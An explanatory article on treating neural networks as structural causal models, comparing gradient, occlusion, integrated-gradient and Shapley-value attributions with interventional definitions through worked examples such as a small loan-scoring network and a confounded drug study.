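# Structural causal models for explaining neural network predictions

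## Background: saliency maps and structural causal models

A structural causal model (SCM) is a mathematical description of a system in which an equation computes each variable from its direct causes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the framework in the 1990s, and researchers in medicine and the social sciences use it for questions such as whether a drug helps the people who take it. Neural network researchers also use it to explain why a network produced a particular prediction. They treat the network's inputs as causes, the network as the mechanism and the prediction as the effect. An explanation then describes what happens to the prediction when someone sets an input, or a value inside the network, to a different value.

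A more familiar kind of explanation is the saliency map, which gives every input a score for its contribution to the prediction.

### A network and one of its predictions

A neural network takes a list of numbers as its inputs and computes one or more output scores. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) examines a network that classifies photographs. Each photograph has 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 150,528 inputs. The network outputs a probability for each of 1,000 classes, such as "pomeranian" and "tennis ball".

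Several layers lie between the inputs and the output. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before it and passes them through a simple function, usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for a given input. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a large set of labelled examples, about 1.3 million images in this case. After that the weights no longer change, so the network is a fixed function f from inputs to output.

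*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing causal claims about networks, writes a small network in this way:

H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂)

Here X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are the activations of two hidden layers, and Y is the output. This network is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same activations and output.

Explaining a single prediction means identifying which inputs account for the output, and by how much. This is a narrower task than understanding how the network works in general, and it applies whether or not the prediction is correct. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) formalized the task in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Given an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and a reference input x′, called the baseline, the explanation is a list of numbers (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the attribution of input i, meaning the contribution of xᵢ to the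 prediction f(x) relative to the baseline.

The baseline is there because people who blame an event on a cause usually have in mind what would have happened without it. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that it makes no sense to ask how far an input is responsible for an output until someone has specified what the input should be instead. For photographs, a common choice is an entirely black image. Another option is to compare the prediction with the average output over a whole dataset.

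### Three ways to compute a saliency map

A saliency map is the set of attributions for all the inputs of one example. For a photograph, it is usually a heat map over the picture, bright where the attributions are large.

The oldest of the three methods uses the gradient, which is the list of derivatives of the output with respect to each input. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the size of a pixel's weight is an obvious measure of its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any one image I₀, with weights equal to the derivatives of the class score at I₀. The method takes the absolute value of each derivative and, for colour images, keeps the largest of the three values at each pixel. A small change to a pixel that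 is bright in the resulting map would change the score a lot. Backpropagation, which computes derivatives from the output back to the input, produces the whole map in a single pass.

These maps carry information about where things are. Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition, with a network whose training labels named the objects but gave no locations. Their error rate was 46.4 per cent, compared with 29.9 per cent for the winner. However, locating the object may not reveal everything that drives the score, because a network may also rely on the background.

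The gradient is known to sometimes assign zero attribution to an input that affects the output. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a one-input network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat after that. If the input is 2 and the baseline is 0, the output changes from 0 to 1, and the only input must be responsible. Yet the derivative at x = 2 is zero, so the attribution is also zero. The gradient describes the effect of very small changes around the present input, and it can miss the effect of the larger change from the baseline.

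Occlusion makes a larger change directly. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the classifier's output at every position. In one picture of a dog with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the most probable label became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. If p is the patch under the square, its attribution is

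aₚ = f(x) − f(x with p replaced by the reference value).

Occlusion can be used without access to the inside of the network, but it requires running the network separately for every position of the patch. In the one-input example, replacing 2 with 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion correctly gives an attribution of 1.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, keeps the derivatives but collects them along the whole way from the baseline to the input. The way is a straight line, on which α = 0 is the baseline and α = 1 is the input:

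aᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

In the one-input example, the derivative is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half. The integral is therefore 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1. In general, the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, the integral is approximated by a sum over points on the line, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to come within 5 per cent of it.

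Completeness fixes the total but leaves open how to divide it. Take the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers, with the input (1, 3) and the baseline (0, 0). The output is 1, and the methods share it out differently:

| Method | Attribution in the one-input example | Attributions of x₁ and x₂ for the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Occlusion, one input at a time | 1 | 1 and 1 |
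| Integrated gradients | 1 | 1 and 0 |

Setting either number to zero brings the minimum to zero, so occlusion attributes the full change to each input, and the two attributions add up to twice the actual change. Integrated gradients credits only x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number everywhere along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues mention another method, from the economics of cost sharing, that gives each input one half. They concede that preferring one of these results is "somewhat subjective".

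Large networks show the same disagreement. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They attribute much of this disagreement to choices that users rarely see, such as the baseline and the path. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which deals with language models, still uses gradients and integrated gradients for comparison. But deciding which of two conflicting maps is right requires a definition of what it means for an input to contribute, and causal models are one possible source of that definition.

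### Structural causal models and interventions

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define an SCM by four components:

- exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model
- endogenous variables, whose values the model itself determines
- one equation for each endogenous variable, which computes it from its direct causes
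- a probability distribution over the exogenous variables

The equations also define a directed graph. Each variable is a node, and an arrow runs from one variable to another if the first appears in the second one's equation. The graph usually has no cycles, so once the exogenous variables have values, one can compute the rest by working through the equations in order. All the randomness in the system comes from the exogenous variables.

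A game with two dice makes a small SCM. The numbers on the dice, U₁ and U₂, are exogenous. The endogenous variables are their sum and their difference:

X = U₁ + U₂, Y = U₁ − U₂

Both dice have arrows to X and to Y, and there is no arrow between X and Y. Suppose a player sees only that the sum is 2. Both dice must show 1, so the difference is 0. Now suppose instead that the scorekeeper writes down 2 as the sum whatever the dice show. The difference is 0 only when the dice match, which still has probability 1/6.

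The scorekeeper performed an intervention. An intervention on a variable replaces its equation with a constant, here X = 2, and leaves every other equation and the distribution of the exogenous variables unchanged. Pearl writes this as do(X = 2), where "do" is the do-operator. The idea is older than the notation. Bareinboim and colleagues trace it to econometrics in the 1940s, and two economists in 1960 called the procedure "wiping out" an equation. Work on networks has adopted the same definition. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) defines intervening as setting a variable to a value "independent of its usual causes".

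The definition assumes that replacing one equation leaves the others intact. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, point out that this assumption does not always hold in real systems. Giving patients a treatment may change their behaviour or how they report their symptoms, and then the equation for the outcome differs from the one in the model.

### Observing a value and setting it

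The difference between observing and setting a variable matters in practice when two variables share a cause. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease. Resistance usually comes with high blood pressure, and doctors tend to prescribe a drug when they see this symptom. Resistance is therefore a cause of both taking the drug and surviving. All resistant patients survive if they take the drug, and 70 per cent survive without it. Of the other patients, none survive with the drug and 30 per cent survive without it.

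With the probabilities in the example, 10,000 patients would on average divide as follows:

| Patients | Take the drug | Of these, survive | Do not take it | Of these, survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant (2,500) | 2,150 | 2,150 | 350 | 245 |
| Not resistant (7,500) | 750 | 0 | 6,750 | 2,025 |
| All (10,000) | 2,900 | 2,150 | 7,100 | 2,270 |

Let x = 1 mean that a patient takes the drug and y = 1 that the patient survives. The conditional expectation E[y | x] is the average of y over the cases in which x happens to have a certain value:

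E[y | x = 1] = 2,150 / 2,900 = 0.74

E[y | x = 0] = 2,270 / 7,100 = 0.32

On these figures the drug looks excellent. The interventional expectation E[y | do(x)] is the average of y when somebody sets x for everyone. If a health official orders the drug for all 10,000 patients, the doctors' habits no longer matter. The 2,500 resistant patients survive and the rest die. If the official bans the drug, 70 per cent of the 2,500 survive and 30 per cent of the 7,500, which makes 1,750 + 2,250 = 4,000 patients:

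E[y | do(x = 1)] = 2,500 / 10,000 = 0.25

E[y | do(x = 0)] = 4,000 / 10,000 = 0.40

Patients who take the drug survive more often by 42 percentage points, yet giving it to everyone lowers survival by 15 points. Both results are correct. They differ because resistant patients make up 74 per cent of those who take the drug but only 25 per cent of all patients. If r stands for whether a patient is resistant, the two expectations are

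E[y | x] = Σᵣ P(r | x) E[y | x, r]

E[y | do(x)] = Σᵣ P(r) E[y | x, r]

The survival rates E[y | x, r] are the same in both lines. Only the weights differ, because observing that a patient takes the drug gives evidence about whether the patient is resistant, while ordering the patient to take it does not.

Confounding occurs when x and y have a common cause that makes E[y | x] differ from E[y | do(x)]. Wang and colleagues give the example of a job-training programme. Motivated people are more likely to enrol and more likely to find work anyway, so a simple comparison of those who enrolled with those who did not overstates the programme's effect. An analyst who has measured the common cause can correct for it with the second formula. If the common cause is hidden, more data of the same kind will generally not help. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost all SCMs, observations alone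 do not determine the effects of interventions.

They add that the difficulty disappears for anyone who has the equations, because they can compute any effect directly. Medical researchers rarely have the equations. But anyone who has a trained network's weights has every equation between the input and the output, and can change a number and run the network again.

Sarpong and Commey describe most attribution methods, including all that use gradients, as measures of association that become causal only under further assumptions about the data. This claim seems too strong when the attribution is meant to describe the network itself, because a derivative or an occlusion score comes from the function f, not from correlations in the data. Their objection is stronger when someone uses a saliency map to draw conclusions about the objects in a photograph or the person behind a loan application.

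The question is whether treating a network as an SCM explains its predictions more accurately than saliency maps and attributions drawn from correlations. This approach requires specifying exactly which inputs or activations an intervention may set, to what values, and what stays the same when it does.

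## How to build a causal model over the input, the network and the output

Building an SCM of a trained network takes little work because each neuron already computes its value from neurons in the layer before it. Each neuron supplies one variable and one equation, and the connections supply the arrows of the graph. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, state this as a proposition about feedforward networks, in which all connections run from earlier layers to later ones. They also treat the inputs as endogenous variables, caused by exogenous variables that stand for whatever in the world produced their values. Several inputs can share one of these causes, as when the lighting of a scene affects many neighbouring pixels.

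Other papers treat the input as exogenous, as *Certified Interventional Fidelity* does with X. The choice is mostly notational, but it matters for interventions on the input. An intervention replaces a variable's equation, and an exogenous variable has none, so inputs should be endogenous in a model used to study the effects of setting them.

The SCM also needs a probability distribution over inputs. The position paper *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) defines the SCM as the network paired with a distribution of inputs, such as arithmetic prompts, that represents the behaviour under study. Pairing the same language model with a distribution of factual questions therefore gives a different SCM, which has the same equations but may have different average effects.

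### A network with three neurons

Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a small network. Its inputs are the applicant's income x₁ and debt x₂, both in tens of thousands of dollars. It has two hidden neurons and one output neuron:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 2)

y = 2h₁ − 3h₂

For an applicant with an income of 5 and a debt of 3, the hidden neurons take the values 2 and 1, and the score is 4 − 3 = 1. The intervention do(x₂ = 2) changes the hidden values to 3 and 0, which raises the score to 6. Of the 5-point increase, 2 points come through h₁ and 3 through h₂.

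Someone who cares only about inputs and outputs can remove the hidden neurons by substituting their equations into the last one:

y = 2 ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 3 ReLU(x₂ − 2)

Chattopadhyay and colleagues prove that this works for any number of layers. Starting at the output, one replaces each hidden neuron with its equation, layer by layer, until only inputs remain. In the graph, the hidden nodes disappear and new arrows run from the inputs straight to the output. The reduced SCM gives the same result as the full one for every intervention on the inputs, including the score of 6 for do(x₂ = 2).

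We cannot use the reduced SCM to answer questions about the hidden neurons, because it does not contain them. In the full SCM, do(h₂ = 0) gives this applicant a score of 4. Many different networks also reduce to the same equation. For example, a second network could have the neurons k₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − 2x₂) and k₂ = ReLU(3x₂ − 6) and the output y = k₁ − k₂. It gives every applicant the same score as the first network, but setting the first hidden neuron to 1 gives our applicant −1 in the first network and −2 in the second. An explanation in terms of inputs therefore applies to both networks, while an explanation in terms of neurons may not.

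In a causal model of a network, the useful information is in the size of the effects, and the graph alone explains very little. Finding out which variables affect which others can be the main result of a medical study, but a network's designer has already decided which neurons connect. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026), which studies how neurons act together, notes that intervening on single neurons reveals a link to all the neurons downstream and so just reproduces the architecture.

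### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence step by step and updates a hidden state using the previous state and the new input. If one variable h stood for the state at all times, h would appear on both sides of its own equation and the graph would contain a loop. Such an equation may not have a unique solution. For example, h = h + x has no solution unless x is zero, and then every value of h is a solution. Chattopadhyay and colleagues point out that SCMs with loops may not determine a unique probability distribution for their variables.

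The remedy is to unroll the network in time, which means giving every step its own copy of the variables. With subscripts now standing for time steps, a very simple recurrent network becomes

h₁ = x₁, h₂ = 0.5h₁ + x₂, h₃ = 0.5h₂ + x₃

All arrows now run forward in time. If the output at each step equals the state, substitution gives y₃ = 0.25x₁ + 0.5x₂ + x₃, so each output depends on the current input and all earlier ones.

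When a network uses each output as its next input, earlier inputs cause later ones within the computation, whatever their relations in the outside world. In the simple example, the second input would be x₂ = y₁ = x₁. Raising x₁ by 1 then adds 0.5 to y₂ if x₂ stays fixed, but 1.5 if x₂ changes with x₁. Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained a network of this kind on NASA flight recordings. To let the later inputs respond, they ran the network again over every training sequence with the chosen input set to its new value.

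Language models raise the same issue when they generate text. There is no loop within a single pass because, as *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) explains, a mask stops activations at later positions in the text from affecting those at earlier positions. But every word the model produces becomes part of its next input, so anyone who changes a word in the prompt must decide whether to keep the answer fixed or let the model write it again.

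### Three roles for the network

The query determines how much of this structure an SCM needs. In the simplest case, the whole network is one fixed equation, y = f(x), and the query is what the output would be if certain inputs had other values. Running the network once more, with those values, gives the answer.

*What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) describes explanations of networks as simplified SCMs that should keep the causal relations a user cares about. A gradient saliency map corresponds to an SCM in which a linear function replaces f, so its causal predictions can be checked against the network. In the loan network, the slope for debt at the applicant's current values is −5. The linear SCM therefore correctly predicts a score of 6 for do(x₂ = 2). For do(x₂ = 0), it predicts 16, but the network's actual score is 10.

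In its second role, the network is a graph of internal variables, which permits queries about its parts. McGrath and colleagues studied a language model with seven billion parameters and asked how the score of its most likely next word would change if one layer's output were replaced with its output for a different prompt. They write the score after the intervention as π(x | do(A = a(x′))), where A is the layer's output, x is the original prompt and x′ is the other one. The total effect includes the responses of all later layers. The direct effect holds the later layers at their original values, so it includes only what the layer itself contributes to the final score. Neither effect can be defined in an SCM that has only one equation for the entire network.

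The network can also be a variable itself. Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*, use a graph in which training choices, such as the optimiser, determine the network, and the network and an input together determine the prediction. A query in this SCM might be what score the same applicant would have received if the bank had trained its network with another optimiser. If Y_h(x) is the prediction for x after training with the choices h, the effect is

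Y_h(x) − Y_h′(x)

With a fixed random seed, this difference is as well defined as the others, but it takes far more computation because it requires training a second network, whereas the earlier queries require only a second run. Karimi and colleagues avoided most of this training by using an existing collection of 30,000 small trained networks, with fewer than 5,000 parameters each, to test how closely saliency maps follow predictions.

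### Real features and inputs

Janzing and colleagues use separate variables for the real feature x̃ⱼ, which is a property of the object or person, and the input xⱼ, which is the number that goes into the network. In the bank example, the applicant's actual debt is a real feature, and the debt entered on the form is an input. The two normally agree, so the equation for the input is xⱼ = x̃ⱼ. The intervention do(x₂ = 2) replaces this equation with a constant for x₂. The applicant still owes 30,000 dollars and earns 50,000, but the network now receives a 2.

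This separation means that one can find out what the network does without knowing the causal relations in the world. Income and debt affect each other in people's lives in ways that are hard to specify, but those arrows connect x̃₁ and x̃₂. No arrow connects x₁ and x₂, so changing one input does not change the other, and the new score follows from f. The same holds when one averages over the inputs that the intervention does not set. It also does not matter whether the predicted condition causes the features. A disease causes its symptoms, but y is only the output that a diagnostic network computes from those symptoms. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the only causal knowledge one needs is that the inputs cause the output.

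However, the answer describes only the network, so it would be wrong to tell the applicant that repaying 10,000 dollars will raise the score by 5 points. If the applicant gets the money by selling a flat that brings in 10,000 dollars of rent a year, income falls to 4 as debt falls to 2, and the score rises by only 3 points, to 4.

Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, call it crucial to distinguish the causal structure that a network induces from the causal structure of what the network is about. Advising the applicant requires an SCM of both. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) builds one in which concepts in the world cause the data and the data cause the prediction, so a change to one concept can affect the prediction through other concepts. The network's equations need no verification, but the paper acknowledges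 that the equations among the concepts usually take deep domain knowledge to write and that no automated method can verify them.

### Pixels, filters or concepts

The variables so far have been inputs and neurons, because the network's equations relate them. For a photograph classifier, the resulting SCM has more than 100,000 inputs and a great many neurons. Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018), in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, accept that such a model is technically correct but argue that it is a poor explanation. It may be true that a certain neuron caused the network to detect a pedestrian, but the user wants to ask about the pedestrian's head, which no variable represents.

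Narendra, Sankaran and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Deep Learning Models using Causal Inference*, used convolution filters as their variables. A filter detects one small pattern anywhere in an image and outputs a grid of numbers, with high values where the pattern appears. Narendra and colleagues reduced each grid to its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. They drew an arrow to each filter from every filter in the layer before. Then they ran images through the network and switched off a random 10 per cent of a layer's filters so that the data would include interventions. Finally, they fitted a linear regression to predict each filter's norm from the norms in the preceding layer.

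Coarser variables make an SCM easier to read, but the network's own equations no longer apply to them, so new equations may have to be estimated. In the loan network, for example, the hidden values (2, 1) and (1, 2) have the same norm but give scores of 1 and −4, so the score cannot be computed from the norm alone.

To check their estimates, Narendra and colleagues classified a set of small photographs with the fitted equations alone and compared the accuracy with that of the real network:

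| Network | Accuracy of the fitted SCM | Accuracy of the network |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.902 | 0.910 |
| LeNet5 | 0.830 | 0.706 |
| ResNet32 | 0.727 | 0.924 |

Narendra and colleagues call these results satisfactory, which seems generous, at least for the last two networks. The SCM of LeNet5 is more accurate than LeNet5, so the two must disagree on at least 12 per cent of the photographs. For ResNet32 they must disagree on almost 20 per cent. An SCM that is supposed to explain a network should also reproduce its mistakes, which accuracy on the correct labels does not measure. They also tried reducing each filter to a single yes-or-no value. The best fitted equations then predicted the individual filters with an average accuracy of 98.7 per cent, but the SCM as a whole did worse than guessing.

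They used the SCM of VGG19 to rank filters by how much accuracy fell when they set a filter's norm to zero. They considered it an advantage that nobody had to remove filters and retrain the network. But one can also set a filter to zero in the real network and run it without retraining, which gives the exact effect that the fitted SCM only approximates.

Harradon and colleagues tried to learn variables that people would recognise. They inserted autoencoders, small networks that compress activations into a short code and then reconstruct them, at several depths of a network. They trained the autoencoders to produce sparse, spatially smooth codes and, above all, reconstructions that left the network's final output unchanged. Each part of the code was a candidate concept. They then switched concepts off at random, each with a probability of 0.1, recorded what happened to the later concepts and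 the output, and fitted a probabilistic causal model to the results.

They applied the method to networks that recognised birds or pedestrians, and interpreted each concept by looking at the images with the most similar codes. In one pedestrian network, a concept that seemed to follow a person's outline had an average effect of 0.097 on the output probability, and one that seemed to respond to feet had an effect of 0.0007. This is closer to what a user would want to know than a ranking of filters. The evidence is thin, though, because the concepts were named by looking at a few examples, and the paper gives no measure of how well the fitted model matches the network.

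Both papers are early, and Narendra and colleagues believed theirs was the first to apply causal inference to the components of a network. Later researchers have mostly kept the idea of learned concepts but moved to sparse autoencoders, which describe each activation with a few features from a large set. *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (2026) trains one on the language model GPT-2 Medium, with 256 features of which exactly 13 are active for each example, and builds a causal graph over them. *Beyond the Black Box* (2025) does something similar for image generators. It records which features are most active for each of 10,000 images and uses a standard algorithm to infer the arrows. The algorithm works from observations, which is an odd choice for a network because a researcher with the weights could switch a feature off and see what changes.

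The learned features also may not be the right variables. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a sparse autoencoder finds one economical description of the activations, and that others may fit equally well. For example, if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, the method they examine will not produce separate features for them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a finding that sparse autoencoders extract seemingly meaningful features even from networks with random weights, so a sensible-looking feature is weak evidence that the network has learned the corresponding concept.

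Another approach starts with a hypothesis about the algorithm a network uses. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) represents this algorithm as a small deterministic causal model, with nodes for its input, intermediate steps and output. The researcher then sets an intermediate step to the value it would have for a different input, makes the corresponding change inside the network, and checks whether both changes have the same result. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses this approach to argue that the language model Llama handles cyclic concepts, such as months, by ordinary base-10 addition. The variables have a clear meaning from the start because the researcher chose them. The difficulty is finding them in the network.

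Some relevant variables may not appear in the input. Hesse and colleagues show that image classifiers also use the absence of concepts. For example, a network may score "Irish setter" higher because the picture lacks another breed's snout. They define a variable C that is 1 if a concept is in the picture and 0 otherwise, and count a neuron as encoding the concept's absence if changing C from 0 to 1 lowers the neuron's activation. An ordinary saliency map doesn't show the missing snout because it assigns credit only to pixels in the picture.

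### Choosing the question

A researcher who has a trained network's weights knows its equations and can also carry out any intervention on it, while many interventions that matter in medicine or economics are impossible or unethical. The researcher can run the same input through the network twice, once with a change and once without, whereas nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug.

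Joshi and colleagues regard claims about what a model would have done with the same prompt as largely unverifiable. This seems too strong when the claim is about setting particular activations to particular values, since researchers can run that intervention. Their view is more convincing for claims about concepts, because researchers may not know which activations to change.

Choosing the question remains difficult. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a small system. An input X is 0 or 1. Two internal variables copy it, A = X and B = X, and the output Y is 1 if at least one of them is 1. Suppose a researcher looks for the part of the system that produces the output, and tests each candidate by setting everything outside it to 0. A alone, B alone, and A and B together all reproduce the output for both inputs, so the test does not distinguish between these three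 explanations. Preferring the smallest does not settle the choice, because A and B are interchangeable.

Intervening on A and B shows which explanation is correct. Under do(A = 1), the real system outputs 1 even when X is 0, but the explanation that contains only B predicts 0. Similarly, do(B = 1) rules out the explanation that contains only A, which leaves the one with both variables. The researcher knew every equation from the start but still got three answers to the earlier query, compared with one here.

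## Setting an input versus observing it: the case against observational attribution

Suppose the bank's form also asks for the applicant's rent, and the network receives this number but gives it a weight of zero. The rent then has no effect on any score. Still, people with high incomes tend to pay high rents, so someone who sees only the rent can guess the score better than someone who sees nothing. Some attribution methods give the rent credit for this, and Janzing and colleagues consider that a mistake. Their argument runs as follows:

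1. An attribution should describe how the network uses its inputs.
2. Inputs are usually correlated with one another.
3. Observing one input therefore gives information about the others.
4. So an attribution based on observing an input can credit it with the effects of other inputs, even if the network does not use it at all.

The argument concerns a popular family of attributions called Shapley values.

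### Shapley values

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's earnings among its members. Imagine that the members join one at a time, and that each receives the amount by which the earnings rise when they join. This amount depends on who is already there, so a member's Shapley value is the average over all possible orders. If v(S) is what a group S earns on its own, member i of a team of n receives

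φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here S runs over all groups without i, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i. For a team of two, the formula becomes

φ₁ = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1, 2}) − v({2})]

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) explain in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that the Shapley value is the only way of dividing a group's total among its members that has certain attractive properties. One of these, the dummy property, is that a member who never adds anything receives nothing.

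When the method explains a prediction f(x), the members are the inputs and the earnings are the output. The difficulty is v(S), which should be the output when only the inputs in S are known. A network cannot run with some inputs missing, so one has to fill in the rest and average the results. There are two common ways to do this:

conditional expectation: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

marginal expectation: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

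X is a random case from the data, x_S contains the explained case's values for the inputs in S, and R is the set of remaining inputs. Suppose S contains only the rent, and the applicant pays 3,000 dollars. The conditional expectation is the average score of the applicants who pay 3,000 dollars. The marginal expectation is the average score of all applicants after the rent on every form is changed to 3,000 dollars. In both versions, the baseline v(∅) is the average score over all applicants, and the attributions add up to the prediction minus this average.

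Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based their widely used SHAP method on the conditional expectation. Because this is hard to compute, their general-purpose algorithm assumes that the inputs are independent and approximates it with the marginal expectation. The two are equal under that assumption, but when inputs are correlated, the values the software computes can differ from SHAP values as defined.

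### An input the network does not use

Janzing and colleagues show the difference with a function of two inputs that uses only one of them, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data, both inputs are 0 in half of the cases and both are 1 in the other half, so they are always equal. For the case x₁ = x₂ = 1, the values of v are:

| Known inputs | Conditional expectation | Marginal expectation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
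| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only in the row for x₂. In every observed case with x₂ = 1, x₁ is also 1, so the conditional expectation is 1. The marginal expectation sets x₂ to 1 in all cases and leaves x₁ alone, so x₁ is still 1 only half of the time. The Shapley value of the unused input is then

conditional: φ₂ = ½ (1 − ½) + ½ (1 − 1) = ¼

marginal: φ₂ = ½ (½ − ½) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0

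The input that the function does use gets 1/4 in the conditional version and 1/2 in the marginal one.

Here x₂ receives credit even though it never changes the output. Janzing and colleagues point out that this does not violate the dummy property, because the property applies to the game v, not to the function f. Under conditioning, learning x₂ raises v from 1/2 to 1, so x₂ is not a dummy in the game. A theorem about dividing a game's earnings fairly therefore does not guarantee that an attribution describes the network.

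Conditional Shapley values can give a large share of a prediction to an input that the model does not use. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes a function y² with an unused second input x. In a rare case both inputs are 5, and in all other cases x is 1 and y is 1 or 2. When both are 5, the output is 25, which is about 22.5 above the average, and conditioning gives half of this difference to x. The paper reports the same effect in a linear model that predicts diabetes progression from ten measurements. The model uses only three of them, but the conditional Shapley values of the other seven were not zero.

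### Why setting an input gives the marginal expectation

The marginal expectation is the interventional expectation for the network's inputs. Because no arrow in the SCM connects one input to another, do(x₂ = 1) leaves x₁ with its usual distribution:

E[y | do(x₂ = 1)] = ½ f(0, 1) + ½ f(1, 1) = ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½

The same reasoning works for any set of inputs S. If r stands for a combination of values of all the other inputs, then

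E[y | x_S = a] = Σᵣ P(r | x_S = a) f(a, r)

E[y | do(x_S = a)] = Σᵣ P(r) f(a, r)

These are the two formulas from the drug example, with r in place of resistance to the disease. The second is the marginal expectation. It breaks the link between S and the other inputs, but the other inputs stay correlated with one another because each r is a combination that occurs in the data. Some versions of Shapley values draw every missing input separately, which breaks those correlations too, although an intervention on S does not require it.

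Janzing and colleagues conclude that Lundberg and Lee's approximation was conceptually right, and that researchers who "improve" SHAP by estimating the conditional expectation more closely are making it worse. They support this with experiments on linear functions, for which they take αⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]) as the correct attribution of an input with weight αⱼ. The marginal version came much closer to this value than the conditional one, both on simulated data and on smartphone measurements of human activity. But this formula is exactly the interventional Shapley value of a linear function, so the marginal version was almost certain to do better. The experiments therefore add little to the argument, which rests on the premise that an attribution should describe the network.

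### Gradients and occlusion are already interventions

It would be wrong to extend this criticism to every saliency map. Chattopadhyay and colleagues define the individual causal effect of an input as the change in the output when someone sets that input to a new value α and leaves the others as they are in one particular case u:

ICE(α) = f(u₁, …, α, …, uₙ) − f(u₁, …, uᵢ, …, uₙ)

If α is uᵢ + ε, then dividing by ε and letting ε shrink to zero gives the derivative:

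ICE(uᵢ + ε) / ε → ∂f/∂xᵢ

For the loan applicant with an income of 5 and a debt of 3, raising the debt input by 0.1 lowers the score from 1 to 0.5. Dividing this effect of −0.5 by 0.1 gives −5, the slope from the previous section. A gradient is therefore the effect of a very small intervention on one case, per unit of change in the input. Occlusion is a larger intervention on a whole patch of pixels. Neither formula contains a probability distribution.

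*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) offers some experimental support. In one test, researchers moved each input of a trained network by one standard deviation and measured the average change in its predictions. These effects correlated strongly with gradient attributions, and more closely on linear data than on nonlinear data. This is expected, because the slope of a linear function predicts the effect of a change of any size.

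Researchers classify these methods inconsistently. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) lists occlusion among methods that construct interventions, whereas Sarpong and Commey count gradients as associational. Joshi and colleagues also classify feature attribution as associational, but they treat a change to a model's prompt as an intervention. A gradient is the limit of such changes, so it should be classified as interventional.

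LIME, which fits a linear function to the network's outputs around one input, is another borderline case. It switches parts of the input off and runs the network on the result, so its regression summarises the outcomes of interventions. Chattopadhyay and colleagues object that a regression finds correlations, not causes, which would be a fair criticism if LIME used observed data. Lundberg and Lee's algorithm uses a regression like LIME's, with suitable weights, to obtain interventional Shapley values.

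Conditional Shapley values are observational because they depend on which values occur together in the data. Probes are observational too. Researchers train these small classifiers to predict a property, such as the sentiment of a text, from a network's activations. Joshi and colleagues discuss a layer whose activations predict whether a language model will refuse a request. An earlier layer may cause both the activations and the refusal, in which case changing these activations might not affect the refusal. They also cite evidence that probes can reach high accuracy even on random labels, and that a probe's accuracy does not correlate with how much the property matters for the model's task.

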